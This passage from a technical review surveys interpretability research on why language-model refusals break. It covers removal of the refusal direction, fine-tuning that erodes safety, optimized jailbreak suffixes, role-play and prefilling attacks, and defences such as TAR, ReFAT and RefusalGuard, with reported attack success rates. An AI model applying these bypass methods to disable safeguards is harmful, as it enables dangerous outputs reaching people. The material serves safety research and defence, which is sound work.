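These rates again count a request as a success if any of up to 96 edits worked. When the researchers chose a single edit in advance, using other prompts, SEAM still allowed 58% and 84% of requests in the first two sets. The rate on the third set was 8%, but choosing five edits in advance raised it to 90%. A single edit to the TAR model succeeded on 6% and 30% of requests in the first two sets. TAR's resistance may come partly from lost ability, since it scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model.

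Kuo and colleagues attribute the failures to the assumption, built into defences against fine-tuning, that an attacker must teach the model harmful behaviour. But a model has already learned a great deal of harmful information from its original training text, and refusal training only discourages it from giving that information. Removing a direction takes away this discouragement, so the attacker doesn't need to teach the model anything.

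Combining two defences, TAR and ART, makes both harmful fine-tuning and removing the direction less successful, but does not stop either attack. On Llama 3.1 8B without a defence, fine-tuning succeeded on 76.6% of requests and removing the direction succeeded on 99%. TAR alone lowered these rates to 50.4% and 83%. ART alone barely changed the rate for fine-tuning (76.8%) but lowered the rate for removal to 65%. With both defences, the rates were 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for removal.

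Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection for open-weight models requires eliminating the harmful knowledge itself, which existing fine-tuning defences don't do. Attackers might still find it easy to remove the refusal direction from a model without that knowledge, but the model would have much less harmful information to give once it complied.

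## Does fine-tuning break safety through the same few directions?

Fine-tuning and removing the refusal direction don't seem to work through the same few directions. If they did, a defence against one should help against the other, but Kuo and colleagues found that it often doesn't. A developer can also weaken refusal unintentionally by fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data, such as ordinary instructions or maths problems. The model may then answer harmful requests it used to refuse.

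This is puzzling if safety depends on only a few of a model's weights, because training for an unrelated task should mostly change the others.

### How few weights refusal depends on

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in two Llama 2 chat models that matter for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Setting less than 3% of the weights to zero raised attack success from 0% to over 90%. In the 7B model, average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. The researchers also divided each weight matrix into ranks, simple components that add up to the whole matrix. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, badly weakened refusal. After one such edit, the model answered 71% of plainly stated harmful requests and still scored 58% on the general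 tests.

These percentages cover only the part of the safety mechanism that the researchers could separate from the model's other abilities. When they removed the weights that mattered most for refusals, including those that ordinary answers also need, accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing the most important rank alone lowered accuracy to 38%.

Three per cent of the weights is also too large a share for unrelated training to leave unchanged. If a random change is made to all the weights, any chosen 3% of them will contain about 3% of its squared length, so the part of the change in those weights is about 17% as long as the whole. It is therefore only puzzling that unrelated training affects the sensitive directions if they make up far less than 3% of the total.

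Wei and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning has to change the safety-critical weights to break refusal. They fine-tuned the 7B model on ordinary instructions while freezing the weights most important for safety first. With 10 training examples, attack success was 53% with nothing frozen, 34% with almost half the weights frozen and 23% with two thirds frozen. With 100 examples, the rates were 94%, 94% and 89%. Fine-tuning can therefore break refusal without changing the weights that refusal seems to depend on most, perhaps by creating new mechanisms that bypass the original one.

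Even with some weights frozen, fine-tuning could still break safety through a shared direction in the activations. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so training could change the unfrozen weights to cancel a refusal signal that the frozen ones still produce.

### How curvature could bend training towards safety

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose a way for unrelated training to reach even a very small set of sensitive directions. They measure damage as the drop in the log-probability of ideal answers to safety-related prompts. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights, the damage is approximately

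$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta.$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small step in each direction of weight space changes the model's answers to those prompts. The theory assumes that only $d$ of the $n$ directions affect those answers much.

If the landscape were flat and the fine-tuning update were random, an average of $d/n$ of the update's squared length would lie along the sensitive directions. For a model with eight billion parameters and 1,000 sensitive directions, that is one part in eight million, so the component along those directions would be about 0.035% of the update's length. Harmless fine-tuning should then do almost no damage to safety.

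But training follows the slope of the new task's loss, and the slope changes as the weights move. After a short training time $t$, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g + O(t^3),$$

where $\theta^*$ is the starting point, $g$ is the gradient of the new task's loss there, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Even if $g$ has no component along the sensitive directions, $Hg$ may have one.

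Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ for the new task and $s$ for safety, and the loss of the new task is $-u - 0.2us$. Both weights start at zero, where the slope with respect to $s$ is also zero, so the first step changes only $u$. Once $u$ has grown, raising $s$ also lowers the loss. After time $t$, $u$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $0.1t^2$. If the damage to safety is $s^2$, it grows from about 0.01 at $t = 1$ to about 0.16 at $t = 2$.

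If the task had instead pushed $s$ from the start, so that $s = 0.1t$, the damage would have been 0.01 and then 0.04. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 4 when the overlap is there from the start, compared with 16 when curvature causes the damage.

Springer and colleagues generalize this into the alignment instability condition. A model meets the condition if its safety is sensitive to only a few directions, the new task's gradient barely points along them at first, and curvature then bends the training path into them. They conclude that early in training, the damage to safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. Damage that grows this way stays small at first and then climbs steeply, which could explain why safety sometimes seems to collapse suddenly. It would also explain why blocking the sensitive directions only at the start fails to protect a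 model.

### What the theory assumes and what its experiments tested

The theory assumes that the original model already answers safety-related prompts ideally, that training takes infinitely small steps on a smooth loss, and that the weights stay close to where they started. Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable, which is true only where the curvature condition holds.

The proof of the fourth-power law also has a gap. It shows that the damage is at least a term in $t^4$ minus an error that may be as large as a multiple of $t^3$. For small $t$, the error can be larger than the $t^4$ term. At $t = 0.1$, for example, $t^3$ is 0.001 and $t^4$ is 0.0001. The lower bound may then be negative, in which case it doesn't show that there is any damage. The proof as written therefore doesn't establish the law in general, though the law holds in the example with two weights and further assumptions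 might make it hold more widely.

Springer and colleagues tested the account's claims that few directions are sensitive and that overlap with those directions predicts harm. They did not measure how damage grows with training time. They also did not measure how strongly curvature bends the path, because that would have taken too much computation.

For the first, they estimated $F$ from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated it. A matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 directions with any sensitivity, so some concentration was certain. A comparison with another ability is more informative. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of estimate in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, using 100 safety prompts and 100 science questions. Sensitivity was concentrated for both, but more so for safety, where the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the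 measured total, compared with 27% for science.

To test whether overlap predicts harm, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score for each weight change $\Delta w$:

$$\mathrm{OS} = \Delta w^\top F\, \Delta w.$$

A judge model rated the answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The original Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.11. After training that changed all of its weights, it scored between 1.38 and 1.77 when the training data was maths problems, dialogue summaries or random instructions. Training on bad medical advice raised the score to 3.65, risky financial advice to 3.82 and openly harmful answers to 4.51. Overlap was clearly higher for these three datasets than for the other three. But overlap failed to identify a set of 100 ordinary instructions that other researchers had picked for their similarity to harmful data, even though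 training on them raised the score to 3.70.

The prediction failed for low-rank adapters (LoRA), where overlap had no clear relation to harm. This very common kind of fine-tuning uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to each matrix. Springer and colleagues suggest that adapters may introduce new dominant directions, or that curvature matters more for them, but they tested neither idea. Training Llama with adapters on maths or summaries left its harm score at 1.10, so fine-tuning does not always weaken safety.

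Even where the score works, it is limited as a forecast. Calculating it requires the finished weight change, so someone has to fine-tune the model first. It also grows with the square of the update's length, so a larger update in the same direction scores higher.

### Safety and usefulness share directions

Some defences try to remove the part of a fine-tuning update that would damage safety and keep the rest. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether this is possible in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each untuned model's weights from those of its aligned version and found the directions that accounted for most of the difference. The share of the fine-tuning update along these directions was about the same for harmful and useful fine-tuning, and no higher than for random directions. If the directions carried safety in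 particular, harmful fine-tuning should have moved the weights along them more than useful fine-tuning did.

Yet movement along these directions had unusually large effects on both useful and harmful learning. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on maths problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, which raised its maths accuracy from 47% to about 60% and its harm score from 1.55 to 2.16. When they kept only the part of the update along the top half of the alignment directions, accuracy was 55% and the harm score was 1.80. With the same number of random directions, accuracy was 52% and the harm score was 1.68.

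Removing these directions was no better at filtering out harm. Harm and accuracy fell together, and accuracy fell faster than when the researchers removed random directions. The main directions of harmful updates also overlapped more with those of useful updates than with those of the alignment update, even though alignment and harmful training change safety in opposite ways.

This explains the puzzle more simply than curvature does. Changing the weights along a direction can affect safety because it affects nearly everything the model does. Training on a new task would then move the weights along that direction from the first step, and damage would grow as the square of training time. The experiments by Springer and colleagues fit this explanation equally well, because they measured the overlap but not how it arose.

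### One direction in the activations, many in the weights

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety has no separate linear subspace in weights or activations. Arditi and colleagues removed one direction from the activations and left most other abilities intact. The two groups looked for different things, though their findings seem to contradict each other.

Suppose that a weight matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into an addition to the residual stream. If fine-tuning changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, the component of its output along the refusal direction changes by

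$$\hat{r}^\top \Delta W\, x.$$

With 4,096 inputs, $\hat{r}^\top \Delta W$ is a list of 4,096 numbers. Any list whose dot product with the inputs from harmful prompts is negative will weaken the refusal signal. One direction in the activations therefore corresponds to thousands of directions in the weights of a single matrix. Fine-tuning can also weaken the signal by changing earlier layers, which changes $x$. Or it can keep the signal the same and change how later layers respond to it.

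Springer and colleagues prove that if safety in a layer of width $d$ depends on only $r$ directions in the activations, the sensitive part of a $d \times d$ weight matrix has at most $rd$ of the matrix's $d^2$ dimensions, or a fraction $r/d$. For $d = 4{,}096$, this limit is 0.02% with one direction and 2.4% with 100.

Arditi and colleagues edited the weights to remove $\hat{r}$ from all the matrices' outputs while leaving the rest of those outputs unchanged. Fine-tuning doesn't target $\hat{r}$, but it may reduce the same component as a side effect of an update that mostly teaches the model something else. A filter based on the update's main directions will therefore remove the new skill too.

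The activation-space test used by Ponkshe and colleagues can also miss a working refusal direction. They compared the directions along which activations were largest for maths prompts and for two sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts. For example, each activation might consist of two numbers. The first depends on topic and typically has a size of 10 for both harmful and harmless prompts. The second is 3 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. The first number accounts for more than 90% of the squared length in both groups, so their main directions are identical. But if the first number has the same average in both groups, the difference between the group means lies entirely along the second.

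### Does fine-tuning move the refusal direction?

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, recalculated the difference in means during training and compared it with the original. They fine-tuned three chat models with adapters on a mixture of reasoning problems and general dialogue. In all three, the direction drifted throughout training, most sharply in the first pass through the data, and the drift was strong in the layers near the output.

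Drift alone doesn't show that refusal has weakened, since a model could keep refusing along a new direction. The researchers therefore tried to prevent the drift. They recorded the component of each training example's activations along the original refusal direction and penalized changes in it. They called this constraint ProCon. The table gives the average attack success rate over six tests, four of which used jailbreaks.

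| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Mild anchoring throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong anchoring at the start only | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong early anchoring plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

The models learned the reasoning task about as well with anchoring as without it. On Llama 2, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 66.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 66.4% with early anchoring. Adding the safety examples without anchoring lowered attack success on Llama 2 only to 35.3%, so anchoring itself also helped reduce it.

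This is fairly good evidence that changes along the refusal direction cause some of the damage. The results for Llama 3 suggest that they don't cause all of it. Mild anchoring barely helped there, and a rival method that doesn't use the refusal direction had an attack success rate of 31.4%, lower than early anchoring's. The rival method shifts early learning onto parts of the model where changes do little harm to safety. Anchoring may work partly in the same way, by restraining the large early updates in general.

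The constraint was also less effective when the training data included 100 harmful examples. In that case, early anchoring lowered attack success on Llama 2 from 67.1% to 39.8%, and to 15.2% when combined with the safety examples.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, extended the idea from one direction to a refusal cone. After fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on just 10 harmful examples, they found that harmful prompts activated the original cone less strongly and that the cone itself had rotated. They also measured how much of the training pressure on an activation, $\Delta h$, lay within the space spanned by the cone:

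$$\frac{\lVert B B^\top \Delta h \rVert}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert},$$

where the columns of $B$ are the cone's perpendicular directions. This share rose as attack success rose.

The paper's defence, RefusalGuard, keeps the model's weights fixed and learns small edits to its activations, penalising any part of an edit that lies within the refusal space. Learning the edits without this penalty quickly damaged refusal, so fixing the weights does not explain the protection alone. After training on the 10 harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B answered 69–75% of harmful requests with ordinary adapters and at most 2% with RefusalGuard. For Gemma 2 9B, the rates were 68–74% and at most 3%.

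The protection lowered accuracy on grade-school maths, from 76% with adapters to 67% with RefusalGuard for Llama, and from 71% to 60% for Gemma. The attack success rate here is the share of requests that the model did not refuse. A separate harm score improved less, from 3.78 to 1.85 for Llama on one of the test sets. RefusalGuard protects a model only while the person training it chooses to use the penalty, so it can help a developer who wants to keep a model safe but can't stop an attacker who has the weights.

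### Does the model still recognize harm?

A fine-tuned model might stop refusing harmful requests because it no longer recognizes them as harmful, or because recognizing them no longer leads it to refuse. Guo and colleagues argue for the second explanation. In their account, safety training links the model's existing representation of harm to refusal, and later training can disrupt that link while the representation remains.

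They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary instructions, starting from the standard chat model and from two versions with extra safety training. The table shows the share of harmful requests each version answered after fine-tuning.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, adapters | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
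| Standard chat model | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |

Adapters delayed the damage but did not prevent it. Attack success still reached at least 52% after fine-tuning on the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety.

Training all the weights also considerably damaged Llama's other abilities. The standard model's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The damage was more clearly specific to safety in Qwen 2.5 7B. After 100 examples, the attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, while the MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

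To see whether the refusal signal survived fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues converted the activation at each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. They compared the scores for words that open refusals with the scores for words that open compliant answers. In the fine-tuned Llama, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and further.

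Next they copied activations from the model as it was before this fine-tuning into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. This result doesn't show where in the network the damage lies, because the next word depends almost entirely on the final activation, and copying it would restore nearly the whole preference in any case. Copying activations from earlier layers restored less, which is more useful to know because it suggests that the later layers had learned to override the signal.

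Guo and colleagues' sensitivity measurements have a similar problem. In one matrix of the last layer, the sensitivity of refusals to weight changes rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They treat this as a sign of a fragile route. But they calculated sensitivity from the gradients for fixed refusals, which grow when a model assigns those refusals a lower probability. The increase may therefore have resulted from the loss of refusal rather than caused it.

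The ease of restoring safety is better evidence that fine-tuning leaves much of the safety mechanism in place. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, training on 10 safety examples brought attack success back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the response with the opening words of a refusal, with no further training, lowered attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. This result is harder to interpret, because Qi and colleagues found that models with no safety training also continue a refusal once it has begun.

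If this account is right, fine-tuning attacks and removing the refusal direction both stop a model from refusing requests it still recognizes as harmful, but they may act at different layers. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning did the most damage near the output, while the most effective refusal directions often come from the middle layers.

### Unlearning refusal from harmless requests

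*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the mildest results for ordinary training data. After Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned with adapters on ordinary instructions, its harm score on a standard set of harmful requests was only 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5. Guo and colleagues also found a low attack success rate for adapters after 100 examples. Du and colleagues found far more damage with adapters, but they trained on more than 16,000 examples for ten passes and tested mostly with jailbreaks. The effect of harmless data therefore depends heavily on how much the model is trained and how it is tested.

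How much fine-tuning weakens safety also depends on how the model would have responded to the examples before training. Wang and colleagues trained models to answer harmless requests that the models tended to refuse. A content filter flagged none of the examples, but the same Llama model's harm score rose to 2.82, compared with 4.64 after training on openly harmful answers. Qwen3 4B's score rose to 2.08, from 1.00 with ordinary instructions. The models learned to stop refusing harmless requests, and this carried over to harmful ones.

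One would expect this carry-over if harmful requests and wrongly refused harmless ones trigger the same refusal mechanism. Joad and colleagues found a shared core in eleven kinds of refusal, which is consistent with this explanation. But the amount of carry-over varied with the training data. Llama initially refused 91% of the requests in one training set and 94% in another, yet after training, attacks succeeded 69% of the time with the first set and 5% with the second. Wang and colleagues think the second set let the model learn a narrow exception, so its general tendency to refuse barely changed.

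They also compared the weight changes that different training data produced early in training, using one type of attention matrix. The changes from the harmless data that damaged safety had a cosine similarity of 0.62 with those from ordinary instructions, but only 0.30 and 0.14 with those from two harmful datasets. The changes from ordinary instructions were almost as similar to the harmful ones, at 0.29 and 0.11. In the 5% of weights where the damaging and ordinary updates differed most, the damaging update was slightly closer to the harmful ones than the ordinary update was, at 0.23 against 0.20 for one dataset and 0.13 against 0.04 for the other.

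Even the updates from the two harmful datasets had a similarity of only 0.26, although both datasets trained the model to comply. All the runs started from the same adapter, which may have made their updates more alike. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken refusal through quite different overall changes to the weights. The updates might still share a small component that causes most of the weakening, because much of any update reflects the topics and style of its training data.

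## Do optimized prompts work by suppressing the same direction?

An ordinary chatbot user can only choose the words of a prompt, but optimized prompts still get models to answer harmful requests. Such prompts usually consist of the request followed by a suffix found by automatic search, which often looks like gibberish. If suffixes work by lowering the component that directional ablation removes, they exploit the same weakness as ablation. Someone who knows the refusal direction might then find working prompts more easily.

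### Why words are harder to search than numbers

An attacker who edits activations can follow the gradient in small steps, but replacing a token in a prompt changes its whole vector at once. The new vector may be far from the old one, so the gradient at the old token can be a poor guide to the effect of the change. Trying every prompt is infeasible, because Llama 3's vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{51}$ strings of ten tokens. An attacker also can't just pick the best token for each position in turn, since the effect of each token depends on the others.

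In Fort's experiments, controlling the same length of output took about 200 times as many tokens by replacing them as by editing their activations.

Adding a suffix to a prompt also has side effects that editing the activation directly can avoid. Suppose a harmful request has a component of 4 along the refusal direction, and the model refuses whenever the component is above 1.5. An attacker with the weights can subtract 4 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. A suffix that lowers the component to 1 will also change other parts of the activation, possibly including those that represent the request. The model might then stop refusing but give a useless answer.

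### Testing whether a prompt acts through the direction

If a suffix acts through the refusal direction, it should lower the activation's component along that direction, and restoring the component should bring the refusal back. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, define measures for the first part. Let $x$ be the activation at the end of a harmful request, $x_s$ the activation once the suffix is added, and $r$ the difference in means. The push is the fall in the component, scaled by the length of $r$, and the orthogonal shift is the size of the change at right angles to $r$:

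$$\text{push} = r^\top x - r^\top x_s, \qquad \text{orthogonal shift} = \lVert (x_s - x) - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top (x_s - x) \rVert.$$

If $r$ is (1, 0, 0) and a suffix changes the activation from (4, 1, 0) to (1.5, 3, 0), the push is 2.5 and the orthogonal shift is 2.

Restoring the component would give (4, 3, 0). If the model still complies, the suffix must also work in some other way. If the model refuses again, the suffix must have lowered the component, because resetting an unchanged component would have no effect. But raising the component makes models refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it might cause a refusal even if the suffix works mainly in other ways.

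### What successful prompts do to the direction

Arditi and colleagues examined one optimized suffix that worked on many requests to Qwen 1.8B. They ran the model on 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with this suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The optimized suffix lowered the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while the similarity stayed high with the random suffixes.

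They also looked at the eight attention heads that normally add most to the refusal direction. These heads usually attend to the tokens of the harmful request. With the optimized suffix in place, the heads attended mostly to the suffix and added much less to the direction. The suffix plausibly works by drawing attention away from the harmful request, so that these heads pass on less evidence of harm, but this result comes from one suffix and one small model.

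Yu and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B: searched suffixes, prompts rewritten by a second language model, prompts evolved by repeated variation and selection, and templates written by people. For each attack, they averaged the change in activations from the original requests to the prompts that succeeded. In all four cases, the average change pointed away from the refusal direction much more than expected by chance. Setting the activations' component along that direction back to its average for unmodified harmful requests disabled all four attacks without making the models write worse.

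These are averages over successful attacks, so some individual prompts could have worked differently. But the averages do show that very different ways of writing a prompt can have a common effect. In the same experiments, prompts succeeded less often than removing the direction outright. The table gives attack success rates for the undefended models.

| Model | No attack | Searched suffixes | Rewriting by another model | Evolved prompts | Human-written templates | Direction removed |
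|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.1% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 85.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 28.7% | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% | 92.8% |

On Llama 3, two of the attacks did worse than simply asking.

If optimized prompts work by suppressing the direction, training a model to refuse without it, as ReFAT does, should help against them. On Gemma 7B, ReFAT lowered the success rate of searched suffixes to 11.6%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary refusal training on the same prompts. But a defence trained against disturbances to the input tokens' vectors did almost as well, at 14.9%, even though attacks that removed the direction from that model still succeeded 64.4% of the time. A model can therefore resist most suffixes and still depend heavily on the direction. Perhaps suffixes can no longer reduce the component along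 the direction enough in such a model, while removal eliminates all of it.

Results for Llama 2 suggest that suffixes can do more than lower this component. When Arditi and colleagues kept the default system prompt, removing the direction worked on only 4–23% of HarmBench requests. Suffixes optimized separately for each request worked on 34.5% for the 7B model, 28.0% for the 13B and 36.0% for the 70B. If the suffixes only lowered the component, removing it should have worked at least as well, unless the suffixes pushed it far below zero. They may also have weakened the effect of the written safety instructions in the system prompt. In Qwen 7B and 14B, whose system prompts contain no such instructions, the two attacks worked about equally well.

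After ReFAT training, some of the suffixes that still worked on Llama 3 made the model answer in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that a direction calculated from ordinary English instructions doesn't cover these cases.

Prompts also have trouble suppressing several directions at once. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* tested a version of Llama 3 8B trained to have several refusal directions. Prompt attacks reduced the activations' cosine similarity with five of them by 10–58%, but did not suppress all of them.

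### What predicts whether a suffix transfers

A suffix found for one request sometimes works on others, so researchers can compare successes with failures, which they cannot do by averaging over successful attacks alone. Ball and colleagues generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 combinations per model. They tested how well they could predict success from the push, the orthogonal shift and the alignment of the original request, meaning its component along the refusal direction without a suffix.

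The table shows the effect of each measure when all three are considered together. A positive number means higher values of that measure are associated with more success. The last column is the share of the variation in success that the three measures explain.

| Model | Alignment of the request | Push | Orthogonal shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
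| Vicuna 13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |

Each effect is the change in the log odds of success when a predictor increases by one standard deviation. A push one standard deviation larger multiplies the odds by $e^{3.05}$, or about 21, for Qwen and by about 2.9 for Llama 3.2. Push was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna, where the alignment of the request mattered more. The orthogonal shift had a much weaker effect in most models, and the sign of that effect varied. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation.

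These results fit the idea that suffixes act through the refusal direction, but they are correlations. Ball and colleagues measured the push just before the answer begins, when the component already reflects much of the model's decision, so it may be low whatever led the model to comply. The measures also explain only a fifth of the variation in Llama 3.2, the hardest of the four models to attack.

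Transfer between models is harder to explain. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than the reverse, and successes from Qwen to Llama 3.2 were too rare for any of the three measures to predict reliably. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared transfer with how similarly two models' activations arrange the same harmful prompts. Within model families, more similar pairs had more transfer (rank correlation 0.91), but between families, more similar pairs had somewhat less (−0.34). A shared arrangement of activations can't explain both results by itself.

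### Do different attacks use different features?

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for features that predict jailbreak success without assuming that a refusal direction matters. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on five models. They then trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict each attack's success from the activation of the last prompt token. On attack methods that appeared in the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in three models and at least 70% in the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

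The probes did much worse on an attack method left out of training. Their average accuracy was typically under 70% and often below chance. The main exception was a Mistral model with no explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of prompts.

That conclusion is compatible with a shared refusal direction. Suppose the component along the direction is $h - f$, where $h$ is how strongly the model represents harm and $f$ is how strongly it represents a fictional setting. Suppose also that the model refuses when this component is above 1. A plain harmful request has $h = 3$ and $f = 0$. Rewriting the request might lower $h$ to 0.5, while a role-play prompt might leave $h$ at 3 and raise $f$ to 2.5. Both attacks reduce the component to 0.5. A probe trained on rewritten requests could learn to rely only on $h$, and would wrongly predict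 that the role-play prompt fails. Pan and colleagues found something like $f$ in Llama 3.1 8B, where a direction for fictional scenes weakened the main refusal direction in a later layer.

However, a probe that learned the component would work on both attacks, and Kirch and colleagues' probes did not learn such a general rule. The probes may have learned easier clues, such as the style of methods that usually succeed. The main probes also used activations averaged over all layers, which could obscure a direction that is clear in only some of them. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features.

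They also used the probes to change activations. Edits guided by a small nonlinear network increased or reduced harmful answers more than edits guided by a linear probe, with little loss of general ability. They take this as evidence that the relevant features are nonlinear. But the nonlinear edits could adapt to each activation in several steps, and they were tested with more settings. The linear edit moved every activation the same way along the probe's weights, which may be a worse direction for control than a difference in means. The nonlinear probes were only modestly more accurate at predicting success.

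A follow-up, *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026), explains one successful prompt at a time. The method compares the activations for a jailbreak with those for the plain request that the model refused. It then restores sparse-autoencoder features one by one, each at a single token, until the model refuses again. In a Llama model, this took six changes on average, while earlier methods often failed after 20. In early layers, the most important changes were at the tokens of the request, but in later layers they were almost entirely at punctuation and the fixed tokens that follow the request.

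This pattern would make sense if attacks interfere with different features early on and the effects later combine to affect the decision to refuse. The experiment doesn't show that the later effects share one direction, because the method selected a separate set of features for each prompt.

### Recognizing harm and complying anyway

The separate directions that Zhao and colleagues found for harmfulness and refusal make it possible to check whether a model that complies still registers the harm. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both directions during successful attacks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and became nearly perpendicular in the late layers, where the researchers compared three types of attack:

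- Role-play prompts left the harmfulness component high and lowered the refusal component.
- Requests rewritten by another model lowered the harmfulness component, while the refusal component stayed active.
- Requests disguised as programming tasks lowered both.

The rewritten requests are the clearest evidence against a single shared mechanism, because the model answered them even though its activations still pointed along the refusal direction. This seems to conflict with the results of Yu and colleagues, who found that the same kind of attack moved activations away from the refusal direction they used. But they took that direction from the last token of the user's turn, so it may have included much of what Chua and colleagues measured at the last token of the request and call harmfulness. So "suppressing the refusal direction" can mean different things depending on the token and layer.

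Chua and colleagues also measured activations while the model was writing its harmful answers. The harmfulness component was high again for the role-play and rewritten prompts, and moderately high for the programming tasks. The refusal component rose too, but the model kept answering. They did not test suffixes found by search. They also did not restore either component to see whether refusal returned, so these measurements show what accompanies a successful attack more than what causes it.

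Kumar and Ahuja cite another experiment in which the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Earlier work also found that suffixes barely changed the representation of harmfulness, while Arditi and colleagues found that their suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction. Both results can be true if the model represents harmfulness and refusal along separate directions.

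Prefilling, which supplies the opening of the model's answer, is an extreme case because that opening comes after the request and cannot change the activations the model has already computed for the request. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that prefilling reduced the refusal rate of Qwen 2.5 1.5B from 100% to 3%. A harm probe that scores requests from 0 to 1 gave an average of 0.975 to the harmful requests that the model answered and 0.055 to harmless requests.

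Kwon's attempts to restore refusal show why such tests need controls. Replacing the whole activation at the start of the answer with the average for harmful prompts made the model refuse every time. So did replacing it with the average for harmless prompts, which means the disruption itself was enough to cause refusal. Adding only the harm direction throughout the answer restored 48% of refusals, compared with 14% for random directions of the same length. On new prompts, the figures were 42% and 13%. The harm direction therefore has an effect of its own, but part of the result comes from disturbing the model at all.

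Kwon also blocked attention from the early part of the answer to the supplied words. In an untuned model, this reduced the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. Prefilling therefore relies largely on a model's general tendency to continue a text, which exists before refusal training. A single independent researcher ran these experiments on small models, but the results fit Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

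### Does knowing the direction make prompts cheaper to find?

Even if successful suffixes lower the refusal component, searching for suffixes that lower it might not find successful ones any faster. Ball and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B by rewarding suffixes for a larger push against the refusal direction. The best of six reward strengths raised the success rate over 40,000 combinations of suffix and request from about 1.4% to 2.1%, but the two highest strengths lowered it to about 1%. Rewarding the orthogonal shift instead raised success from 1.5% to 2.7% in a smaller test of 2,000 combinations, so the improvement may have little to do with the refusal direction in particular.

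Searches for these suffixes usually aim for a compliant opening to the answer. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) instead tried several versions of a goal that lowers the refusal component. They tested the resulting suffixes on Llama 2 7B and scored the answers in two ways.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Answers without a refusal phrase | Answers judged harmful |
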